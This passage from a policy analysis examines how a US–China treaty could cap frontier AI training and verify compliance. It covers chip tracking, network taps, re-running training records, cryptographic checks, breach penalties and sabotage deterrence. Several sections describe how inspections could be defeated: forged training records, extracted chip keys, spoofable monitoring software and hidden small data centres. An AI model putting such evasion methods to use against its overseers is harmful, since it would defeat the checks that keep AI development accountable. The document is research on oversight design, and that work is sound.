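The figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, come from *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). They include training after the main run, which the older figure leaves out. The author warns that the guess might change from day to day, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use and often train their models to do well on the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a median of about 10, but its individual estimates range from 2 to 400, and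 it calls them unreliable.

Some evidence supports lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3 from the falling price of using AI, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two more estimates close to this, including a guess of 4 by Dario Amodei, but questions how much their agreement proves.

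MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the higher estimate. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Depending on the method of averaging, the estimated fall was 16 or about 60 times a year from 2023 to 2025, and the forecast for the following year was 20 times. A critic on LessWrong objected that the method's results ranged from about 2 to almost 30,000 across levels of capability. But the critic agreed that 3 was too low, and predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold in a year.

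A cap on compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design at several sizes. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from using a few good ones at ever larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the gains would have been far smaller if compute had not grown. Extrapolating the results to 10²³ FLOP suggests that efficiency grows by a factor of only 2.2 a year, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ and left out improvements in data. Epoch AI thinks better data probably explains why models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute,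 and a cap would not stop data from improving.

A factor of 10 a year is a sensible planning figure for how quickly the compute needed to match existing models could fall. It is probably too high for progress beyond those models, because under a halt nobody would be training stronger ones to learn from. To keep the same capabilities out of reach at that rate, the parties would have to cut the cap within two years to 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft requires no monitoring. The sixteen-chip limit would have to fall to fewer than two chips after one year, and would soon cover ordinary home computers.

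The main argument for restricting research is that it would do more than any other limit to preserve the compute cap. If the restrictions halved the pace of improvement, so that a tenfold saving in compute took two years instead of one, a training run at the cap after three years would match a run of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, rather than 10²⁷. But breaches of these restrictions would also be the hardest to recognise.

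### Three other ways around a cap

After the main training run, developers train a model further to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. This post-training can replace some of the main run. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The draft's separate post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP addresses this substitution for models that predate the agreement. Negotiators would also have to specify whether successive runs on the same model count together, since ten runs just below 10²³ FLOP add up to almost 10²⁴ FLOP.

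Developers can also use more computation each time someone runs a model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and Epoch AI found that they were as large an advance as the Transformer on some benchmarks. A cap on training does not count this computation. Scher and colleagues would allow existing models to keep running because, as of August 2025, these did not seem capable enough to contribute much to developing superintelligence. They warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, an agreement would need more intrusive controls on how AI is used.

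That point may have arrived. Contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed exceptionally demanding pieces of code on 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on 8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI considers the increase a sign of help from AI. An agreement signed now would probably have to restrict both the training of new models and the use of existing ones for AI research.

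The easiest way around a cap may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with 3 percent of BERT's training compute. The technique matters most to developers with few chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether it could keep Chinese companies competitive even though Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

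Under the draft, the technical body could leave distillation off its list of approved techniques, but the list does not apply to runs below 10²² FLOP. Anyone could still use these small runs to distill the powerful models that developers have already released for download. A distilled model is unlikely to be much more capable than the original, but every month of delay before an agreement gives developers time to release stronger originals, which raises the level that small, unmonitored runs can reach.

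### A one-page agreement

In an interview reported by Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, Sam Altman said a page could set out the rules on development, testing and monitoring that developers must meet "before anyone proceeds", and how the two countries, or an international body, would oversee them. The MIRI draft is much longer, with fifteen articles and many details left to annexes. Altman's version would aim to keep either country from risking a loss of control in order to win, or from pulling so far ahead that it dominated the other. He thought a ban on recursive self-improvement alone would probably not be enough.

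One advantage of such a text over a compute cap is that tests apply to what a model can do, however little compute went into it, so better algorithms would not erode the limit in the same way. But the text would contain no number that a developer could be caught exceeding. Its effect would depend on how strict the standards were, ranging from a halt if no developer could meet them to shared testing with some oversight if they were easy. Two governments could sign the same text while expecting opposite results, as they might with a limit on "super intelligence".

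A short text could work if experts filled in the standards afterwards. Scher and colleagues expect that the exact thresholds might stay out of the main agreement, as the details of nuclear inspections stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The hardest bargaining would then come after signing. If each country had a veto over the standards, either could prevent the agreement from ever limiting anything.

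## Designing verification

Whichever limit the parties choose, each will want to know whether the other is keeping to it. Before choosing verification methods, negotiators have to settle which rule inspectors will check, such as the MIRI draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They also have to settle who might try to break the rule, how large a breach would have to be to matter, and how quickly inspectors would have to find it.

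The adversary is a government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating and able to enlist every company in its territory. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that this government also has to keep its cheating secret. A single failed attempt may expose it, whereas an openly hostile attacker could keep trying. This favours the inspectors, although a state could first practise on copies of their equipment.

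At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while a thousand would need twelve days. Inspectors who visited once a year would probably come too late to prevent a breakout, in which a state exceeds the limits fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. They would have to find the thousand chips before the run began, so they would need to track chips as well as training runs.

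Many published verification methods are meant to detect breaches larger than a computation just over the MIRI cap. In a July 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Baker and colleagues consider activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the MIRI cap. Verifying a cap that low would therefore require more sensitive checks than most of those they describe.

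### Declared and undeclared computing

Under the system that Baker and colleagues outline, companies would confidentially declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have four questions to answer:

- Did the declared training runs and other jobs happen as described?
- Did those jobs comply with the rules?
- Did the declared chips also do something else?
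- Does the country have chips that it has not declared?

A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, the overall probability of detection is about 30 percent, and spending more on inspecting declared sites would not raise it. The figure is approximate because a state could also combine several small breaches.

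Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle answer all four questions by itself:

| Layer | Evidence | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Weak versions exist; strong ones may need new chips | Relies on chip makers that the other side may distrust |
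| Network taps | Data passing between machines | Early prototypes | The most thorough versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors, with re-running of declared work | Power use and repeatable results | Important technical problems unsolved | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start with little preparation | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
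| Interviews | Contradictions and admissions | Could start with little preparation | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted messages, hacking | Already in use | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make the chips, while developers are getting better at training one model across several small sites that need not look unusual. Inspectors would start with companies' declarations, site visits and monitoring of chip factories. Cameras and repeat visits would then confirm that the chips had not been moved. Scher and Thiergart think countries could begin this immediately if they allowed inspectors in.

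Random checks would make the work manageable. If a fraction *p* of the chips on a register is missing, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Baker and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.5 to 2 million H100 shipments in 2024. If 1,000 of 2 million registered chips were missing, randomly checking about 6,000 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But sampling would not reveal chips that were never registered. Chips that companies bought before an agreement are a particular problem because inspectors would have to reconstruct where they went.

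Newer chips could help by proving their location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would place the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret digital key. According to Scher and Thiergart, the main danger is that someone extracts the key and uses it to fake the chip's location.

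Satellite images, electricity records, financial audits and suppliers' paperwork can help inspectors find suspicious sites. Baker and colleagues treat these as supplements to the six layers, because a state could put a data centre underground or inside another kind of building. Small sites are much harder to spot, since a thousand H100s and their cooling draw between one and two megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories. Still, a state needs builders and suppliers to hide a site, any of whom might reveal it.

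### Checking what the chips do

Many chips already have secure boot, a feature meant to let them start only with approved system software. That software could produce a signed record of every job. A stricter version would slow or disable a chip unless it regularly received a new licence, so even a hidden data centre would soon become useless.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own security technologies and those of its competitor AMD, and manufacturers often cannot fix hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a University of Oxford report, adds that new security features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

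The two governments would also have to trust the chips. Nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the distribution of chemicals in the silicon. They added no components, so even an electron microscope would reveal almost nothing.

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can keep them simple and add them to existing data centres. A network tap, for example, copies or records the data that passes between machines. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a more ambitious device, a "guarantee processor" that sits in a secure enclosure and has direct access to the data moving in and out of an AI chip.

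Estimates of how long such devices would take to develop vary with the design. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install some of them in as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart expect one version of the guarantee processor to take less than two years to design and test. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about taps that capture everything passing between individual chips, because manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware. Taps between servers would be easier to build but would miss more. A single server tap could still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample or short summary of the data.

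Physical sensors measure things such as power use, which inspectors would compare with what the declared jobs should need. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s declares jobs that use 290,000 of its 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. The other 10,000 chip-days would be enough for 8.6 × 10²³ operations, so a gap of about 3 percent could hide a training run almost as large as the MIRI cap. In a data centre with 1.5 million H100s, 1 percent of the chips would reach the cap in about nineteen hours.

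Inspectors could check that a declared training run happened by repeating small parts of it. The company would save copies of the model during training, along with the code and data it used between copies. Inspectors would pick an interval at random, start from the earlier copy, repeat the work on computers they trusted and compare the result with the later copy. If 1 percent of the intervals were false, 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If 0.1 percent were false, the same chance would require 3,000 checks. The size of the data centre would not change these numbers.

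An honest record may not exactly match what inspectors get when they rerun the work, because chips round numbers and the result depends on the order in which they add them. Cankaya proposes that companies record the hardware, the software and how many requests the chips processed together, so that inspectors can reproduce the rounding. It is harder to rule out deliberate forgery, in which a company constructs a record that passes the check without doing the declared work. Baker and colleagues list further tests for this but do not know which would be sufficient.

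### People who might talk

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to its first Gemini models. If each person who knows about a breach has an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 78 percent when 300 people know and 14 percent when 30 know.

A whistleblower programme would try to make each person more likely to report. Staff could meet inspectors regularly in private, see some of what their employer had declared, report anonymously and receive rewards. Interviews might also catch people who did not intend to reveal anything. Baker and colleagues consider these methods cheap and unusually quick to set up, but it is uncertain how well they would work, because a government could restrict the secret to a small, carefully watched team. Automation would make this easier, since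 a project that uses AI for much of its engineering needs fewer people.

Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspectors. A treaty can protect some of this work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses in their treaty database that prohibit interference with satellites and similar national monitoring, and seven that prohibit concealment. All seventeen were in treaties between two states, so they would be natural models for an agreement between the United States and China.

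### How much the layers add

Suppose each layer has a 30 percent chance of catching a particular breach, and the layers are independent. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.7 raised to the power of the number of layers, so three layers have a 66 percent chance of catching it, four have 76 percent and six have 88 percent.

In practice, verification layers share weaknesses. Taps and sensors may depend on the same guards and analysis software, while whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on staff loyalty. The table below shows the effect of a chance that a state finds one weakness that defeats every layer at once. Each layer still has a 30 percent chance of success by itself.

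| Chance that one weakness defeats every layer | Three layers | Four layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 66 percent | 76 percent | 88 percent |
| 20 percent | 60 percent | 68 percent | 75 percent |
| 50 percent | 47 percent | 49 percent | 50 percent |

In the bottom row, going from three layers to six adds only 3 percentage points. Inspectors would gain far more by removing the shared weakness, for example by having different teams run the taps and the sensors.

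Layers can also strengthen one another. A state that tampered with its chips would need engineers to do it, and one of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but they give no detection probabilities, and the 30 percent figure used here is invented. A single layer with a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation each year would also reach 66 percent after three years, but by then the forbidden model might have been in use for a long time.

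### Confirming a fact without learning secrets

Close checks could expose models, code and data to a rival, which is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Cryptography offers a way to reduce it. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to recover the file. Harack and colleagues combine hashes with a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together:

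1. Equipment in a company's data centre records hashes of the code, data and models it uses, and inspectors receive the hashes.
2. The company later supplies the original files to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there recalculate the hashes to confirm that nobody has swapped the files.
4. The computers test whether the work followed the rules.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

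A verification test that returns only pass or fail reveals one bit of information. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 trillion bits, so copying it from a thousand results a day would take over four million years. A single bit could still be valuable if it revealed, say, whether a rival used a particular training method, so the parties would need to control what could be tested.

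They would also have to agree on whose computers to use. Cankaya thinks a chip that both governments trust is unrealistic, and proposes that the inspected state, the inspecting state and a third party each provide their own machines. These would sit in a guarded room inside the inspected data centre, so the files would never leave it. All the machines would receive the same files, and a result could leave only if their outputs matched. The two sides would need to trust only simple shared parts, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light. A machine rigged to cause a mismatch could still leak one bit, so the parties would have to limit how many mismatches they tolerated.

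Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could eventually make the guarded room unnecessary. They are still slow for large models. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single chip took over thirteen minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a lighter proof that takes milliseconds. The company commits to a record of the model's internal calculations and then reveals a few entries for checking. The method applies only to the use of a trained model, so it could not enforce a cap on training.

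Some of this already works between parties that trust each other. According to an article in Lawfare, a law and security publication, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how organisations can inspect each other's code for a confidential test. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system that lets customers re-run selected parts of the work an AI provider did for them. But the system relies on a protected area inside a chip, and rival governments would have good reason to doubt that protection.

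### What engineers built and tested in 2026

One of the simplest proposals is to limit how much data can pass between groups of AI chips. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large updates to its weights, whereas groups of chips running a finished model can each answer their own requests and need to exchange very little. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured this difference on four Nvidia chips in two linked computers. Training produced about one gigabyte of traffic a second between the computers, roughly 100,000 times as much as running a model.

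In another test, a training method that exchanges updates only once every 500 steps cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but the remaining bursts were still easy to recognise. A limit of one megabyte a second would have made the forbidden training impractically slow, while text, image and video generation all stayed below it. Loading a model briefly exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for that.

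Sarbakysh and Moskvin say engineers could install their software in a couple of person-weeks, but they call it "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the inspected company's own machines. A secure version would need separate hardware. The limit would also miss training that fits inside one group of chips, and it might miss some kinds of post-training, which involve much less traffic. The test is good evidence that ordinary training and use look different, but it gives little reason to think inspectors could catch a government that had prepared for them.

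*Network Traffic Hashing*, from the engineering company Amodo Design, measures how fast different hardware can hash the data crossing a network. The company's *Memory Wipes* tests a way to show that a machine has no hidden program or model. The operator fills the machine's memory with data chosen by the inspectors, who then ask for random pieces of it. If all the pieces are there, the memory has no room for anything else. From tests on Nvidia H200 chips, the company estimates that this would take about 24 hours for one of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, or 43 minutes without its disks. At 24 hours each, frequent checks would take up much of an operator's computing time.

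Other parts have been proposed but not built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) designs a tap that works without a jointly trusted chip, and estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed proposals under which a large training run could start only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. It found no prototype and no settled rule for what should happen if one party failed to respond.

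The devices would have to be cheap as well as secure. Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept them only if they cost less than 10 percent of the price of the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1 percent. For ten thousand H100s at the 2025 price, 1 percent would be a little over $3 million.

### Checking a ban on research

A ban on algorithm research would give inspectors far less to observe. A better algorithm may fit in a few pages of code, and researchers can test early versions in runs below the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. A researcher could also discover something forbidden while working on a permitted subject.

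The inspectors would therefore have to monitor people. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for a halt, has a draft treaty that explains how. Inspectors could interview researchers who had worked on banned subjects, monitor where they lived and worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments would also create secure channels for researchers to report accidental discoveries.

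To support the idea, the website cites David Luan, who led an Amazon AI laboratory and estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large computing budget. Monitoring 150 people is feasible, but a useful algorithm could come from someone who has never led a large project. Secret research also needs fewer people than a secret data centre. If each member again had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting the work, a team of five would have only a 2.5 percent chance of exposure. If AI systems did most of the research, there might be hardly anyone to interview.

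### Political choices

Harack and colleagues rate how well states could verify different kinds of agreement, now and after five years of serious effort. They judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources, and that after five years they could also verify rules on what happens inside data centres. Detailed rules on AI weapons would still be difficult to verify, because armies use the weapons on the move and guard them closely. The promise about military operations that Bessent reported from Shenzhen may therefore be harder to check than a limit on training, though it may be easier to make.

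Technology will not settle every question about the inspections, and Harack and colleagues list several choices that governments would have to negotiate. Examining records months later would better protect companies' current secrets, but a twelve-day training run would be over by then. Human inspectors could pursue something unexpected, but they would also retain more of what they saw than software would. Exempting gaming chips would make an agreement much easier to run but leave some capable hardware unmonitored. Chips that need regular licences could stop a breach automatically, but whoever issued the licences could switch off a rival's AI. Each government would also care where the neutral data centre was, since the agreement might collapse while that government's files were there.

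Negotiators also have to decide who employs the inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states inspected each other directly in 95 percent of cases under two-party treaties, while treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors almost half the time. For a large AI treaty, they propose a new inspectorate that would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual readings would trigger inspections automatically, so no state would have to accuse a powerful one. Two governments could begin by inspecting each other directly and set up an institution later.

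### The case against relying on verification

Supporters of verification acknowledge limits that sceptics can cite. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they describe need years of research before use. If better algorithms cut compute needs tenfold a year, a breach that takes 1,000 hidden chips today would take ten in two years. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot hold back a given capability forever. They see it as a way to monitor frontier AI and give societies time to prepare defences.

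False alarms could do as much damage as missed breaches. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. If it screened five million a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise about 1,800 false alarms a year. Treating each one as cheating would destroy the agreement, while dismissing them would give a real cheat an excuse. Cankaya proposes learning the system's usual faults through testing and agreeing beforehand how an investigation would proceed until it identified either an error or a deliberate breach.

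Supporters reply that inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access. They can count chips and install cameras now, even if secure taps take years. They also don't have to catch every breach, because a government that fears exposure may not risk one. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that algorithms improve fast and that training works well across many small sites, and still conclude that a robust system is possible within a few years if the main governments make a serious effort.

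This reply is convincing for a secret project with tens of thousands of chips, which would need a lot of hardware, power and people. It is much less convincing for one with a thousand chips, or for a small research team. A higher cap would therefore be easier to verify at first, though it would also allow more dangerous models.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every method of evasion they considered, but most of those answers have not been tested against a determined opponent. They recommend pilot programmes followed by contests in which skilled attackers try to defeat the equipment. Little money had gone into this work when they wrote. They list $4.1 million in grants for guarantee processors in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. Even $10 million is less than the price of five hundred H100 chips.

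## Providing for breach, revision and exit

Even reliable inspections will not stop a government from cheating if it expects to lose nothing if caught. The parties therefore have to settle before signing how they would respond to a breach. They also have to settle how long the limits last, who can change them and how a state may leave. A government that cannot get out of limits it regrets has more reason to break them secretly.

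### When cheating does not pay

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and nobody finds out in time, but pays a penalty S if somebody does. If the detection probability is p, cheating does not pay as long as

p·S > (1 − p)·G

Equivalently, p must be greater than G / (G + S). With G = 50 and S = 25, p must exceed two thirds. Three independent layers of verification, each with a 30 percent chance of catching a breach, would have a combined chance of 66 percent, which is just too low.

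In the base case of the two-state model, each state's net gain from restraint is 25, so that is roughly what a cheat would lose if its rival went back to racing. The collapse of the deal is therefore a penalty in itself, but its size depends on how dangerous the cheat thinks racing is:

| Believed chance of catastrophe when racing | Loss if the deal collapses, S | Detection probability needed when G = 50 |
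|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 5 | 91 percent |
| 5 percent | 25 | 67 percent |
| 10 percent | 75 | 40 percent |

A government that doubts the danger has little to fear from the agreement's collapse, so the others would have to threaten additional penalties. Sanctions that raised its total penalty from 5 to 100 would lower the necessary detection probability from 91 to 33 percent.

A harsh enough penalty can make up for poor inspections, but it can also keep honest states from joining. Under the formula, a 10 percent chance of detection would be enough if S were just above 450. But inspectors make mistakes and rivals make false accusations, so an honest state also has some chance, f, of being penalized. If f is 5 percent and membership is otherwise worth 25 to an honest state, it will refuse to join once S exceeds 500.

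Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because a state can no longer be sure of avoiding the penalty by obeying the rules. The condition becomes

(p − f)·S > (1 − p)·G

With p at 10 percent, the penalty S would now have to exceed 900 to deter cheating, which would keep honest states from joining. For a penalty to deter cheating without driving them away, p would have to be at least 14 percent, or 7 percent if investigators made half as many mistakes.

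A threat also has to be believable. If a state thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the others would impose a penalty of 100, the threat deters it no more than a guaranteed penalty of 25. Punishing a large economy is expensive, and the United States took five years to go from accusing Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to leaving it.

### Why good compliance can be misleading

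States keep most of their treaties, although they rarely punish one another for violations. In the 1990s some scholars concluded that negotiators worried too much about enforcement. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom countered that states may comply because most treaties require little of them.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements usually bring larger benefits but also a larger temptation to cheat, so they need a stronger threat of punishment. If governments avoid deep agreements that they cannot enforce, most of the treaties they sign will be shallow. A survey of them would then show good compliance and little enforcement, even though a deep treaty without enforcement would fail.

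The incident channel between the United States and China is shallow in this sense. If a government gains only 1 by abusing it, a penalty of 1 and an even chance of detection are enough to deter abuse. Years of good behaviour on the channel would be weak evidence that the same governments would respect a cap on training, where the gain from cheating might be 50.

### Responses to a breach

Under the MIRI draft, a state accused of a breach would first have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the maximum that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The executive council could then order an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council decides on these inspections by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to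 rely on its own intelligence agencies and on what it could infer from the refusal.

If the evidence did point to a breach, the other parties could respond in several ways:

| Response | Time before it hurts the violator | Cost to those who use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the deal | None | The benefits of restraint | Too mild for a state that doubts the danger |
| Sanctions | Months or years | Lost trade | A large economy can endure them |
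| Cutting off chips | Months or years | Lost sales | The violator keeps the chips it has |
| Shutting down data centres | Minutes or days | The risk that the violator does the same | Misses hidden chips and invites abuse |
| Sabotage or military strikes | Hours to months | Retaliation, possibly war | May only delay the project |

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a two-party treaty materially breaches it, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. China has joined the convention. The United States has not, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law. In a larger treaty, a member may suspend its own obligations if a material breach radically changes every party's position, as secret progress towards superintelligence would. Partial suspension lets the injured state start with a measured response, such as training one model above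 the cap while leaving the inspections in place.

Sanctions are a weak threat to the two main parties, since each can veto them in the UN Security Council. They are a stronger threat to smaller states. For example, the Council lifted most of its nuclear sanctions on Iran after Iran agreed to limits in 2015. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke, assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, because nobody could impose large material penalties on them.

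A threat to cut off chips works only on a state that still receives them. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so threatening to withhold them would add little to the penalty for breaking an agreement. If the agreement first loosened the controls, the United States could threaten to restore them, which is one reason to release chips in stages. China could not make the same threat, because American developers do not depend on Chinese AI chips.

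A shutdown would act much faster than sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention three ways to arrange one, although their draft includes none of them. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's data centres. Manufacturers could build locks into new chips so that they ran only with regular approval from several governments. Or the parties could place important data centres in third countries, where others could seize them if a party withdrew. A faster response would also make inspections more useful, because a shutdown could still stop a twelve-day training run that inspectors discovered on its tenth day, when sanctions would be too slow.

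However, a government might use the switch in an unrelated crisis, such as a confrontation over Taiwan. Suppose a state would lose 200 from a wrongful shutdown and sees a 2 percent chance of one each year. Over five years it would expect to lose about 19, most of the 25 it gains from the deal in the base case. A temporary shutdown would do less damage than a permanent one, and requiring a third party's approval would make abuse harder, though slow approval would also help a real violator. None of these arrangements would affect a secret data centre whose chips had no switch.

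### Mutual assured AI malfunction

States might also sabotage each other's AI projects even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could itself prevent a race. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate its rivals and perhaps disable their nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. They would therefore try to stop the project before it was finished, and any state that expected this would not start. The attacks could escalate from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. To make the standoff more stable, Hendrycks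 and colleagues recommend that states make these steps clear in advance and build data centres far from cities. States could later add inspections and joint off-switches.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, as a formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows. A nuclear power would strike first only if it valued victory at more than

[I + (1 − π)·D] / π

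where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if this fails, and I is the cost of the attempt. With I = 10 and D = 1,000, victory has to be worth 1,020 if π is 50 percent, and 9,100 if it is 10 percent. A state that can reliably retaliate is therefore fairly safe if it waits. A state that loses the race to superintelligence may be unable to retaliate at all, so under MAIM it has to attack before its rival finishes. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to win by striking first.

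Critics also doubt that states would know when to attack. Hendrycks has proposed that the trigger be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and developers could approach it so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of such a recursion may already be visible in how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents, but no rival has treated this as a reason for war.

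AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a state could see a threat that isn't there or miss a real one. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it was trying to build superintelligence. Or it might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. More spying would reduce both errors, but the spies could also steal the technology, so each side would have good reason to keep them out.

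Even a well-timed attack might fail to stop a project. MIRI notes that developers can return to a saved copy of a damaged model, and that the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other and carried on developing AI, but more slowly. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons. States could also protect their projects better. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that MAIM would then depend on the threat of missile attacks and be dangerously unstable.

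Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Under any policy, rivals would spy on each other and misread what they saw, so it is better to give them agreed warnings and steps short of war. Sabotage does not have to succeed completely, because defending against it would use up money and time that a developer needs for research. Red lines do not have to be exact either. The United States has never defined which cyberattack would provoke nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

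The reply about the race is persuasive, because rejecting MAIM would not remove the temptation to attack. The comparison with the power grid is weaker, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a state would have to infer a rival's research progress from incomplete intelligence. The two governments might disagree about whether anything had happened.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps. He sees a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose its place as a great power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months and, if they did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three steps hold is then about 25 percent. The figures are personal judgements, but even someone who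 finds each step fairly plausible should hesitate to rely on all three.

Some researchers at RAND would rather make sabotage harder. Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects while they disperse, conceal and harden their data centres. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so there would be no single moment when a rival had to strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over restricting the pace of AI. This advice conflicts with a verified limit, because inspectors need to know where the chips are, and dispersed and concealed chips are hard to count.

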